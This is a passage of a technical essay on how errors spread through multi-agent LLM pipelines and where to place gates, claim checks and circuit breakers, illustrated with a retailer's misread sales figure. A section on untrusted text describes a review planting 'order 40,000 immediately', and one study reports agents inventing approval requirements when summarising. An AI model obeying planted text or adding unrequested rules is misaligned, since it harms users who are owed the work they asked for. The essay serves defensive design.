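The two experiments suggest that errors weaken when the receiving agent has independent evidence and persist when it can only copy. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the inference compares different models and tasks. One experiment asked for a political judgement and told agents to make up their own minds, while the other asked for a complete copy. The retailer could test this more directly by planting 14,000 in the first agent's output and comparing runs with and without the sales report available to the forecasting agent, using the same model and instructions.

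A small experiment in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of evidence. A planner assigned services to providers from short reports and got five of eight cases right. A reviewer given the same reports and the planner's proposal also got five right. A second reviewer, which could also open the full records, got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 records per case.

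The team calculated that the planner and the reports-only reviewer had already made the best decisions the reports allowed, so better reasoning would not have raised their expected accuracy. There were only eight cases, and the errors came from information the reports left out, not from planted falsehoods. But the limitation also follows from a general result. Ao and colleagues prove that agents that only process and relay shared information can't do better on average than a single ideal decision-maker who sees all of it. Real models aren't ideal, so a second look at the same message can still catch an arithmetic slip, but it can't recover a figure the message omits.

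Zeng cites Ao and colleagues, who reported that accuracy fell much more steeply, from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng attributes the difference from the strong model's nearly lossless results to the agents' task, because agents in pipelines that decline this way transform the content instead of copying it. The retailer's agents also transform content, turning a sales figure into a forecast and then into an order. The 97.3% is therefore reassuring about copying but shows little about the rest of the pipeline.

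*Hallucination Cascade* tested chains of three agents in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. The score for unsupported claims, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

The decline could simply mean that Llama-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, because each model seems to have always held the same position. In the published averages, GPT-5.3's score is identical to that of all first agents, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to that of all third agents.

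Comparing different model orders partly separates the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last and about 0.42 when it came first. Reading earlier answers may therefore have reduced its unsupported claims, but by about 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the main result.

Some of the reduction also comes from deleting claims rather than correcting them, which may remove information a later agent needs. The study followed individual claims from one agent to the next and classified 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 11% as deleted, 21% as errors that survived and 7% as errors that got worse. In another 4%, an agent distorted or removed a true claim.

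### One handoff rewritten

The retailer could replace the first agent's message with a form:

| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Water filter, item 2207 | A program, from the product list |
| Units sold | 14,000 | The first agent |
| Source | September sales report, page 3, row 12, with an image of the row | The first agent names the row and a program attaches the image |
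| Status | One reading, not compared with other records | A program |
| Approval rule | Orders above 5,000 units need the buyer's approval | A program, from the purchasing policy |
| Problems noticed | The scan is faint in this row | The first agent |

The figure is still wrong, but the forecasting agent can now check the row and see the conflict. The form also drops the advice to be generous and replaces the invented permission with the actual rule. Each of these changes has a drawback.

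### Which fields to send

Rules and prohibitions are good candidates for fixed fields because agents tend to soften them when they summarise. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs that contained a binding restriction. When the handoff put a deadline ahead of the restriction, a model acting as auditor judged that information about the restriction had been lost in 28% of 120 cases. The share was the same when a summary blurred who was responsible for the approval, and zero when the next step received the restriction directly.

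Agents can also invent restrictions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied agents that summarize their own history when they run out of space for it, then continue from the summary. A small share of the summaries contained permissions or requirements that the record contradicted. In one case, an agent turned an earlier rejection into a general requirement for approval. The agent that continued from this summary asked for confirmation in all four test runs, but in none after the researchers changed the summary to say that no approval was needed. In the retailer's form, a program copies the approval rule from the policy, so no agent rewrites it.

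For facts, a designer has to consider how hard each one would be to find again. Ao and colleagues prove that the message that answers the most questions immediately can be the worst one when it fails. Their result can be translated into an example with the following conditions:

- The retailer has ten regular suppliers, and each is equally likely to have stock or not.
- One emergency supplier has stock, and it could be any of 1,024 companies.
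- The message has room for ten yes-or-no answers. It can either give the stock status of all ten regular suppliers or identify the emergency supplier (2¹⁰ = 1,024).
- In 21 of 22 cases, the next agent needs to know about one particular regular supplier. In the remaining case it needs the emergency supplier.

A message about the regular suppliers settles more than 95% of cases at once. In the others, the agent may have to check up to 1,023 companies one by one, which raises the average over all cases to about 23 checks. A message that identifies the emergency supplier settles only about half of the cases at once, counting lucky guesses, but the agent never needs more than one check for the rest. If the agent could open a full supplier record in one step, the message about the regular suppliers would become the better choice. The designer therefore has to choose the message's fields together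 with the lookups that the receiving agent can make.

The format matters most when a small model relays the message. Zeng recommends choosing a format that suits the weakest model in the pipeline. With the strong model, prose with the precision instruction was as accurate as JSON and used 26% fewer tokens per message, or about 63% fewer counting the model's hidden reasoning. Zeng also suggests having a strong model fill in the form once and weaker models pass it on, but did not test this. If no agent needs to change a field, having a program carry the value forward is simpler because no model has to copy it.

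Any fixed list of fields loses what its designer did not anticipate. The sales report might have a footnote explaining that filters now come in packs of ten, and the form has no obvious place for it. The "problems noticed" field reduces this risk but also lets free text back in. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compares five handoff formats: a free summary, a shorter summary, a summary with an instruction to preserve restrictions, a template that separates facts from local context, and a form with a field for each kind of content. The retailer could run all five on the same reports and count the planted errors and useful details that each one passes on.

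### Whether to send the reasoning

In the recall experiment, most of the influence on later agents came from the reasons in the handoff. Hsu and colleagues repeated the chains with parts of the handoff removed and measured how far the second and third agents' verdicts drifted from the ones they gave on the evidence alone. The average drift was 0.097 with the full handoff, 0.067 without the numerical verdict and confidence level, and 0.021 without the reason.

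The reason could still contain a verdict in words, such as "the case for recall is strong", so the comparison doesn't show whether the effect came from the arguments, the tone or the conclusion. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a specific point from the comments, and the verdicts accompanying the other 95.1% still shifted by 0.147. A filter that searches handoffs for known false claims would have missed almost all of this influence. The reasons did become more negative in tone. The words "exceptional" and "clearly accelerating" in the retailer's original message could have a similar effect on the forecast, even if someone corrected the 14,000 figure.

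Removing the reasoning probably weakens good judgements as well, because the procedure didn't distinguish misleading reasons from sound ones. The experiment can't show how much, because its questions had no right answers. In Shen and colleagues' results, links seemed to spread errors and correct answers in similar proportions, which suggests that the same problem could arise here. Reasoning can also expose a mistake. If the first agent writes that it multiplied 1,400 by ten because it assumed the report counted packs, the next agent can check that assumption.

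A possible compromise is to send calculations and references to evidence but leave out evaluations and advice. The retailer's form would allow "1,400 packs × 10 = 14,000 units" but not "the forecast should be generous". The recall experiment didn't include this version, so a designer would need to test it with both true and false calculations.

How much history to send may also depend on the receiver. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied tasks that one model began and another finished. In both model families tested, dropping the record of the earlier model's steps raised the success rate when a more capable model took over, but lowered it when a less capable one did. The less capable model may depend on work it could not have done itself.

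### Which sources to attach

A source helps only if the receiver can use it to form its own view. For the filter figure, the image of one row may be enough. If the row takes 300 tokens and the report 12,000, sending only the row to four later agents uses 1,200 tokens instead of 48,000. The row alone might omit a column heading or the footnote about packs, so each agent should also be able to open the rest of the report. The reviewer in the experiment by Ao and colleagues similarly opened only the records it chose.

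The source also needs to be independent of the error. For a badly scanned report, the warehouse's shipping record would be a better attachment than an image of the row. Attaching a false document to every handoff would itself do harm. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, false information in the shared input reduced accuracy far more than false information given to a single agent.

An agent may accept the inherited figure even when it has a good source. Receivers in the recall experiment kept more than half of the verdicts that conflicted with their own reading. Hsu and colleagues recommend marking which parts of a handoff have a source behind them and letting receivers weigh the evidence independently of earlier evaluations. The retailer could do this by having the forecasting agent read the row and record a figure before it sees the first agent's 14,000. A program could then compare the two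 figures. This process would add a model call for every report.

### Who may read untrusted text

Some pipelines have to read text from strangers, such as web pages or customer reviews, which may be wrong or manipulative. If the retailer wants to use reviews in its forecast, it can have one agent read them and return only the product code, the number of reviews and the number that mention leaks. The other agents never see the reviews. A review can still make the count wrong, but it can't put an instruction such as "order 40,000 immediately" into a field that holds only a count.

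The choice of model for this position may matter more than the order of the agents after it. The same ten comments shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.07. Hsu and colleagues found no difference between the orders when they compared each chain with its own run without comments. More extreme comments had about twice the effect of mild ones, but showing fifty or a hundred comments instead of ten did not increase the effect.

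These figures don't show that Gemini is the best reader. Its shift was too small to distinguish from zero with 32 cases, and newer models have replaced all three. A model that barely reacts to slanted comments might also barely react to accurate ones, and so be a poor choice for reading reviews. The retailer would have to test candidates with both kinds, such as reviews that report a real fault and reviews that report an invented one.

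Restricting access also conflicts with attaching sources. If only one agent may read the reviews, no later agent can check whether "12 mention leaks" is right. A separate checking agent could open the original reviews and return only "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "unclear". The checker is exposed to the same manipulation as the reader, so it should use a different model and have no tools that could place an order.

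## Placing checks that can stop a message

A well-designed handoff makes a false figure easier to check, but the figure will still spread unless something checks it and holds the message back, which is what a gate does. Gates cost money and add delay, so the designer has to decide where to put them, what they compare a message with, and what happens to a message that fails.

### Where to put a single gate

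Suppose five agents form a chain, and each adopts an error from the agent before it with probability 0.92. *From Spark to Fire* fitted this rate for such a chain, but it describes the copying of a codeword, so false claims may spread less easily. The designer has one gate, which stops 80% of the errors that reach it.

If an error starts at agent 1 and there is no gate, the expected number of later agents that adopt it is

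0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ ≈ 3.26.

A gate directly after agent 1 lets one error in five through, so the total falls to 0.2 × 3.26 ≈ 0.65. A gate directly before agent 5 protects only that agent:

0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.2 × 0.92⁴ ≈ 2.69.

The early gate looks four times as good, but only because the error started at agent 1. Suppose instead that errors start equally often at agents 1 to 4, and that agent 5 delivers the result. Without a gate, an average of 3.26 / 4 ≈ 82% of errors reach agent 5. The late gate stands in the way of all of them and lets 0.2 × 82% ≈ 16% through. The early gate affects only the errors from agent 1:

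(0.2 × 0.92⁴ + 0.92³ + 0.92² + 0.92) / 4 ≈ 67%.

Placing a check earlier in the pipeline limits how far an error spreads, but the check then covers fewer of the places where errors start. The same arithmetic gives the values for intermediate positions.

| Position of the gate | Later agents that adopt an error from agent 1 | Later agents that adopt an error, averaged over origins | Errors that reach the result |
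|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 3.26 | 2.12 | 82% |
| After agent 1 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 67% |
| After agent 2 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 52% |
| After agent 3 | 2.07 | 1.15 | 35% |
| After agent 4 | 2.69 | 1.47 | 16% |

Averaged over the four origins, a middle gate reduces spread more than the earliest or latest gate, and those two reduce it equally. Of the ten pairs of an origin and a later agent, a middle gate separates six, and the earliest and latest gates each separate four.

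If only the last agent does anything outside the pipeline, such as placing an order, the last column matters most. If earlier agents also write to shared memory or send emails, how far an error spreads matters too. None of these positions catches an error that agent 5 itself makes, so catching one requires a gate between agent 5 and the supplier.

### Errors that become harder to recognise

The calculation assumes that the gate works equally well everywhere. *The Hallucination Snowball* tested this with a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) that answered questions about company accounts. A program planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output, most of them altered by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at each stage without access to the accounts. It detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's,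 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The largest drop came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned figures into calculations.

If detection in the five-agent chain fell in the same way when later agents reworked an error, 33% of errors would reach the result with the late gate and 69% with the early gate. The late gate would still protect the result better, but by a smaller margin. This estimate may understate how well late gates work, because some planted figures probably became undetectable only because the writer left them out. In a related test without gates, about 39% of the planted figures had disappeared by the final report.

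In that test, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report when the pipeline had no check, 58.4% when it had a single check after the last agent, and 16.2% when it had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than its method.

The design favoured the gates, however. All the errors entered at the first agent, there were three gates but only one final check, and that check could only record a problem because no agent came after it to correct it. A final gate that returned the report for revision might have done much better. The gates also compared figures with reference values, which many live pipelines don't have.

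The first gate detected 75.4% of the errors, and the other two caught only about five more, raising the total to 76.9%. The paper therefore advises spending on the first gate before the others. But the later gates may have helped by repeating corrections. After the first gate attached its corrections, the planted figure still appeared in 70% of the analyst's outputs, compared with 92% without gates. It appeared in 25% of the writer's outputs, compared with 66% without gates.

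The gates wrongly rejected a correct value once in 266 interventions. In 87 of those interventions, the next agent removed the false figure without inserting the right one. The missing figures probably explain much of the fall in the reports' quality score, from 4.44 out of 5 with the final check to 3.93 with gates. The scorer could not see the accounts, so it gave no credit for accuracy. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 20% to 69%. If a gate knows the correct value, having a program write it into the message seems better than asking the next agent to do so.

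*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends giving priority to checks on the last step, then the first step, then the steps with the most inputs. The team planted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in between did the least because later steps often corrected them, although steps that combined many inputs were also vulnerable. For the same budget, placing checks as *Sherlock* recommends produced better answers than placing them at random or evenly spaced positions.

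The two recommendations differ largely because one experiment planted errors only at the start and the other planted them everywhere. With a budget for two gates, the retailer could reasonably put one after the agent that reads the sales report and one before the order is sent. In the five-agent chain, gates after agents 1 and 4 would let about 13% of errors reach the result, compared with 16% without the early gate. The early gate has a larger effect within the chain, where it cuts the average number of later agents that adopt agent 1's error from 2.69 to 0.54.

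### Checking a message claim by claim

A gate that can only pass or block a whole message blocks its correct claims along with the false ones. *From Spark to Fire* proposes a layer between the agents that checks individual claims and leaves the topology unchanged.

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims, such as "the product is item 2207" and "the shop sold 14,000 units".
2. A small language model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It marks the claim as supported if it follows from them, contradicted if it conflicts with them, and uncertain otherwise.
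3. A policy determines what happens to uncertain claims. The fast mode forwards them with a label. The balanced mode verifies those from agents that combine results or make decisions, and labels the rest. The strict mode verifies all of them.
4. To verify a claim, the layer retrieves evidence from a knowledge base, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether the evidence confirms the claim, contradicts it or leaves it uncertain.
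5. If any claim is contradicted, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. Otherwise it forwards the message and records which claims it has confirmed.
6. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the layer deletes any claims that are still contradicted and forwards the uncertain ones with a high-risk label.

The cap on retries stops two components from returning a message to each other forever. The paper calls it a circuit breaker, but it removes a claim from one message and leaves the agent running. The circuit breakers in the next section halt a component after repeated faults.

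The layer would probably mark the retailer's figure of 14,000 as uncertain, because no confirmed claim supports or contradicts it. The fast mode would forward it with a label. The balanced mode would do the same, since the first agent only reads a report. The strict mode would search for evidence, but could reject the figure only if the knowledge base included a source such as the warehouse's shipping record.

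A wrong confirmation could be worse than no check. If the layer once confirmed 14,000, it would treat later repetitions as supported and a corrected figure of 1,400 as contradicted. The model in step 2 therefore has to avoid false confirmations above all. The team tested several models on human-labelled claims, mostly from real logs. The small model marked 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported, while GPT-4o-mini marked 20.5%. These percentages match one and nine errors in 44 claims, so the test was small. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall (78.8% compared with 71.2%), so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a gate. A larger version of the small model made no false confirmations and was the most accurate of the three.

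### Results, costs and the importance of blocking

The team tested the layer in three frameworks, planting a false claim in every run. They presented the claim in three ways and ran each combination of framework, mode and presentation 120 times. Claims presented to fit the workflow passed far more often than bare ones. The table shows the share of runs whose final result was free of the error, averaged over the three presentations, with the lowest of the three in brackets.

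| Mode | MetaGPT | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast | 93.6% (85.0%) | 98.3% (96.7%) | 76.4% (58.3%) |
| Balanced | 95.3% (88.3%) | 97.2% (95.0%) | 86.1% (76.7%) |
| Strict | 98.3% (95.0%) | 99.7% (99.2%) | 84.7% (76.7%) |

Averaged over all settings, the three modes kept 89% to 94% of runs free of the error, but in one LangGraph setting the fast mode kept only 58.3% free of it. In LangGraph, the balanced and strict modes had similar results and token use, possibly because nearly everything there passes through the hub, whose claims both modes verify.

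The comparison also included three other defences. In self-review, each agent rereads its own message before sending it. AGrail, a published safety guard, replaces any message it judges unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard allows only approved transitions from one agent to the next. The token and delay figures in the table cover only runs that ended in usable completion. The last column is a rough estimate that also counts failed runs, assuming they used as many tokens as the successful ones.

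| Defence | Runs free of the error | Usable completion | Tokens per usable run | Delay (seconds) | Tokens per usable run, counting failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 | 40,000 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 | 24,000 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 | 34,000 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 | 62,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 | 181,000 |
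| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 | 83,000 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the error out by producing almost nothing usable. In one AutoGen setting, 89.2% of runs with AGrail were free of the error, but none produced a usable result. AGrail also did harm when there was little to prevent. A bare false claim reached the final result in under 2% of AutoGen runs with no defence, but only 8.3% of runs with AGrail ended in a usable result. Replacing a whole message probably removes too much that later agents need.

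Self-review and the control-flow guard use the fewest tokens in a successful run, but they fail so often that the fast mode probably uses fewer tokens per usable result. The strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast mode and raises usable completion by five percentage points, which could be worthwhile for a large order but not for a routine summary.

The team also removed parts of the strict mode one at a time:

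| Version | Runs free of the error | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| No blocking or rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without blocking or rollback, the layer used almost five times as many tokens as running with no defence and kept hardly any more runs clean. Labels and warnings evidently did little when the false claim still reached the next agent. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents often noticed a problem and carried on.

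Any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points, so the paper shouldn't treat the 40.0% as unstable on that basis. The result still suggests that splitting messages into claims contributes a lot.

*VReAct* (2026) puts its checks in separate components outside the agent's loop. A controller enforces their verdicts, so the agent can't continue after a rejection. A reviewer agent that only adds a comment to the conversation can't force the agent to stop.

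Every run in the comparison contained a planted claim, so the results don't show how often the checking layer would stop a clean run. The team also built its own knowledge base, and the layer would leave more claims uncertain in a pipeline with poorer reference material.

### Continuing while a check runs

Waiting for a gate delays every run, even those without errors. Ro and colleagues reduce the delay by starting the next steps while the check is still running. The pipeline keeps the new work if the check confirms the output, but discards it and repeats the steps if the check changes the output substantially. On three benchmarks, the method cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%.

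The expected waste is the cost of the steps run during the check, multiplied by the chance that the check changes the output. If the check changes 20% of outputs and two further steps together cost 5 cents, an average run wastes 1 cent. For instructions and tool use, the team quickly compared the wording of the original and revised answers to decide whether they were close enough to keep the results of those steps. That comparison was no better than chance for code and mathematics, so for those tasks the pipeline always repeats the steps when the check revises an answer.

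The retailer could calculate a forecast while a gate checks the sales figure, but the order should wait for the result of the check. Once an action has taken effect outside the pipeline, discarding later work no longer undoes it, and the error becomes harder to correct.

### Combining signals from several stages

A message can be consistent with the one before it and still be wrong. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, addresses this with CHARM, a system that follows a run across its stages. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents.) CHARM calculates three scores between 0 and 1 and halts the pipeline if

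0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × drift + 0.2 × confidence ≥ 0.55.

The evidence score rises when the documents retrieved at the start don't support a stage's output. The drift score rises when the meaning changes unexpectedly between stages, and the confidence score rises when a model becomes more certain than its earlier outputs would suggest. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively, give a weighted total of 0.56, so the pipeline halts. An evidence score of 1 with the other two at 0 gives only 0.40, so even the clearest lack of support can't halt the pipeline by itself. A designer might prefer to let a strong contradiction with the source stop a message without a second signal.

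CHARM detected 89.4% of planted cascades (errors that later stages accept and build on) at an average depth of 2.1 stages, with false alarms in 5.3% of clean runs. A check of the final output alone detected 24.3%, and a model reviewing its own final answer detected 12.8%. The test used GPT-4o in a five-stage pipeline with 1,500 planted cascades. Detections counted toward these rates only if they came within one stage after the error entered. CHARM detected all of the cascades before the last stage, though some too late to count.

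These conditions were fairly favourable. Most errors entered during retrieval or early reasoning, which partly explains the low average depth. Mishra also set CHARM's thresholds on separate samples from the same datasets. When the documents included false ones that closely resembled the correct source, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

Mishra then ran CHARM on 50 naturally occurring failures. It flagged 38, and manual inspection confirmed 34 of these as cascades. The 12 failures it did not flag began in the final stage, too late for CHARM to compare them with anything. The false alarm rate is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports 500 clean runs, but the groups it lists add up to 600.

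If 20 of the retailer's 1,000 runs contained an error, as assumed earlier, a gate with CHARM's rates would catch about 18 of them. It would also stop 52 clean runs, so only about a quarter of the runs it stopped would contain an error.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second gate adds less protection when it misses the same errors as the first. The three gates in *The Hallucination Snowball* used the same program, which helps explain why the second and third caught so few additional errors. Using different models helps, but they still miss some of the same errors.

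The same paper tested how well several models could find the planted figures in the researcher's output. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84 of the 346 errors and Qwen3.5 missed 45. If their misses had been independent, about 11 errors would have escaped both models, but 25 did. Adding Qwen to DeepSeek therefore caught only 70% of DeepSeek's misses, although Qwen caught 87% of errors overall. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash together caught 301 errors, the same number as Qwen alone, so for these planted errors one better checker would have been as effective as two weaker ones combined.

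A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's will approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this pattern when models judged each other. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choices. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They also underrated more accurate models, because judges with a wrong answer marked the correct one as wrong. A weak checker can therefore miss a strong agent's errors and also block its correct work.

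As with voting, a checker from another company isn't necessarily independent of the agent it checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges favour models that make similar mistakes. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve, so upgrading both agent and checker could make each more accurate but the checker less independent.

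Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. In four pairs tested on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A designer can compare candidate checkers in a similar way by giving each one a set of errors the pipeline has made and counting those that both it and the agent's existing checks miss.

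Agreement among agents isn't a safe reason to skip a check, because agents that share a wrong source may all repeat the same error. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) examines whether it is better to check cases with close votes or cases chosen at random. Close votes can point to mistakes, but checking only those would miss errors on which all the agents agree. Checking some unanimous answers at random would guard against this.

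Different evidence may help more than a different model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one was right. The paper concludes that improvement has to come from better models or outside sources. CHARM's optional checking agent uses a different model from the pipeline, receives only the original question and the claim, and searches a separate fixed copy of Wikipedia. It resolved 95.2% of the problems CHARM passed to it, with about twice the computing. The checker was not fully independent of the pipeline, because it used GPT-4o-mini and the pipeline used GPT-4o, both from OpenAI.

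### Rules, tools, models and people

A gate can use a fixed rule, look a value up with a tool, ask another model or wait for a person.

| Check | Suitable for | Main weakness | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Formats, limits and known relations between values | Passes plausible errors | Stop a figure more than three times last year's |
| Tool | Facts that a reliable record contains | Needs an independent, current record | Compare sales with filters shipped |
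| Another model | Text that needs interpretation | May share the agent's mistakes | Check whether a footnote changes the unit |
| Person | Rare, costly or disputed decisions | Slow, with limited capacity | Approve an order above 5,000 units |

Rules are the natural starting point because they use almost no compute. *VReAct* separates rule-based checks from judgements by a model, so a team can measure what each contributes. The retailer's rule would stop 14,000 if last year's figure was 1,300, but it would pass a misreading of 1,900. It would also stop a real jump in sales, so a failed check should trigger a lookup rather than an automatic rejection.

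The best next step for a figure is usually to look it up in the source, because a model without the source can judge only whether the figure is plausible. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, models detected 71% to 98% of the altered percentages in the researcher's output but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which tended to stay believable.

Checks run by models vary widely in price, and the expensive ones aren't always better. Ro and colleagues found that a single check could take up to 28.9 times as long as the original step and cost up to 53.2 times as much, and that some checks lowered accuracy. The best method varied from task to task, so they trained a selector to choose one for each step. A smaller team could compare two or three methods on its own saved errors.

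Some judgements are difficult for models to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. A person is probably still the safer checker for decisions that depend on interpretation and have serious consequences.

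People can review only a limited number of messages, so they should see only those that the other checks flag. In the earlier example, the gate raised about 70 alarms in 1,000 runs. At five minutes each, a person could review the alarms in about six hours, compared with 83 hours for all the runs. Like any other checker, the reviewer needs the original report and the shipping record.

Checks can also become less reliable after the designer has chosen them. The shipping record may stop updating, or a provider may replace the model behind a gate. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between checks when the reliability of one changes without notice, though only in simulations that involve no language models. Seeded trials repeated only after known changes would miss a decline like this. The retailer could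 also send a false sales figure through a copy of the pipeline every week, with real orders switched off, and have someone inspect the gate whenever the figure reaches the forecasting agent.

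## Setting the conditions that halt an agent or a pipeline

A gate checks one message at a time. Suppose the retailer's first agent reads 200 sales reports a day from ten shops, and a new report layout makes it misread almost a third of them. A gate would send most of the bad figures back one by one and let the rest through, and every retry would cost money. A circuit breaker counts bad outputs across many messages and stops the agent when there are too many. The designer has to decide what to count, what limit to set, how much of the pipeline to stop and how to restart it.

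### The three states of a breaker

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, describes a component that sits between a caller and the service it calls. The component is always in one of three states, with names taken from electrical circuits.

- *Closed*: requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a limit within a set time window, the breaker opens.
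- *Open*: the breaker refuses every request immediately while a timer runs.
- *Half-open*: when the timer ends, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. A set number of successes in a row closes it and clears the count. A single failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

The time window keeps occasional failures from adding up over weeks, and the small number of trials protects a recovering service from a flood of requests. The waiting period can also grow from a few seconds to several minutes if the fault persists. Fowler suggests setting separate limits for different faults, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections, and not counting errors that are a normal part of the work.

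A circuit breaker for an agent could count its last 20 outputs instead of using a time window, because the agent's workload may vary a lot from hour to hour.

```
state = closed
results = []                    # flags for the last 20 outputs

for each request:
    if state == open:
        if the waiting period is not over:
            refuse the request and go to the next one
        state = half-open
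        passed = 0

    output = agent(request)
    flagged = check(output)

    if state == half-open:
        if flagged:
            state = open; restart the waiting period
        else:
            passed = passed + 1
            if passed == 10: state = closed; results = []
    else:
        add flagged to results; keep the last 20
        if results contain 3 flags:
            state = open; start the waiting period; alert a person

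    if flagged: hold the output         # this part is a gate
    else: pass the output on
```

Most of the difficulty with agents is that `check` has to detect a wrong answer, whereas in ordinary software it only has to detect a failed call.

### Signals to count

| Signal | What it shows well | Can it reveal a silent error? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong format | A broken tool or a badly written prompt | No, because 14,000 has the right format |
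| Failed checks against a record | Figures that disagree with the shipping record | Yes, if the record is independent and current |
| Contradictions between agents | Different readings of the same facts | Sometimes, but not if every agent relies on the same wrong source |
| Repeated actions | An agent stuck in a loop | Rarely |
| Spending | Loops, long retries and oversized inputs | Rarely |
| Message volume | Agents that keep triggering each other | Rarely |
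| Wrong answers to planted test cases | A general decline in the agent's accuracy | Yes, for the kinds of error the tests contain |

The misread filter figure would have left most of these signals unchanged, since the pipeline made four ordinary handoffs at the usual cost. Contradictions are a particularly awkward signal because their number can fall as an error spreads, as it would here once all five agents had adopted the 14,000 figure and no longer disagreed.

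The signals in the lower part of the table are still worth counting, because doing so takes little effort and reveals other problems. In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, Velida describes a personal assistant for health data that normally makes one to three tool calls per turn. He treats 15 as an early sign of trouble.

A breaker that reacts only to technical faults can also prevent some silent errors. In one scenario Velida describes, a timeout cuts a data service's response short and the agent fills the gaps with invented data. A breaker that stops calls to the failing service would remove the incomplete responses, which would prevent the error if the agent doesn't also invent data when it receives nothing.

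### Caps that need no judgement

Some limits don't require judging whether an output is good. They are simple to enforce and hard for a malfunctioning agent to bypass, as long as a program outside the agent does the counting. For instance, Velida's assistant reaches its data through a gateway that allows at most 100 calls a minute, whatever the agent decides.

**Hops.** A program can count each task's handoffs, or hops. The retailer's normal run has four. If the fourth agent may return its draft order to the third, each revision adds two more, so a cap of eight allows two revisions. The cap stops an error from circulating indefinitely, but it gives little protection against a broadcast, which can reach every agent in one hop.

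**Retries** multiply when several layers retry independently. Suppose the software that calls a data service retries three times, the agent retries the tool three times, and the surrounding program restarts the agent three times. One order can then send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to a service that is already failing. The agent makes 16 separate tool calls in the process, and each can involve sending the whole conversation to the model again. A single retry budget shared by all three layers avoids this.

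The software library in Velida's assistant limits each attempt to ten seconds and the whole request to thirty. In *Pattern*, a short guide to breakers for systems built from many small services, Richardson warns that it is hard to choose a timeout that avoids both stopping healthy calls and causing long delays. The choice is probably harder for agents, because a difficult but legitimate task can take far longer than a routine one.

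Velida estimates that an agent without controls could make 50 tool calls after one service starts refusing requests, at a cost of about $2, and that retry limits and a breaker would reduce the cost to about one cent. These are estimates for one scenario, not measurements. He also recommends capping tool calls and tokens per session, but his system does not yet include those caps.

None of these caps would have stopped the order for 40,800 filters, because the run that produced it was short, cheap and orderly. A daily cap on the value of the fifth agent's orders would have limited the damage, so the retailer should cap what the pipeline can spend on goods as well as on tokens.

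Caps also stop some good work, mostly on the hardest tasks, which need the most steps. They may still be worth having for agents that get stuck, as Wang and colleagues' analysis of failed runs suggested.

### Working out a trip threshold

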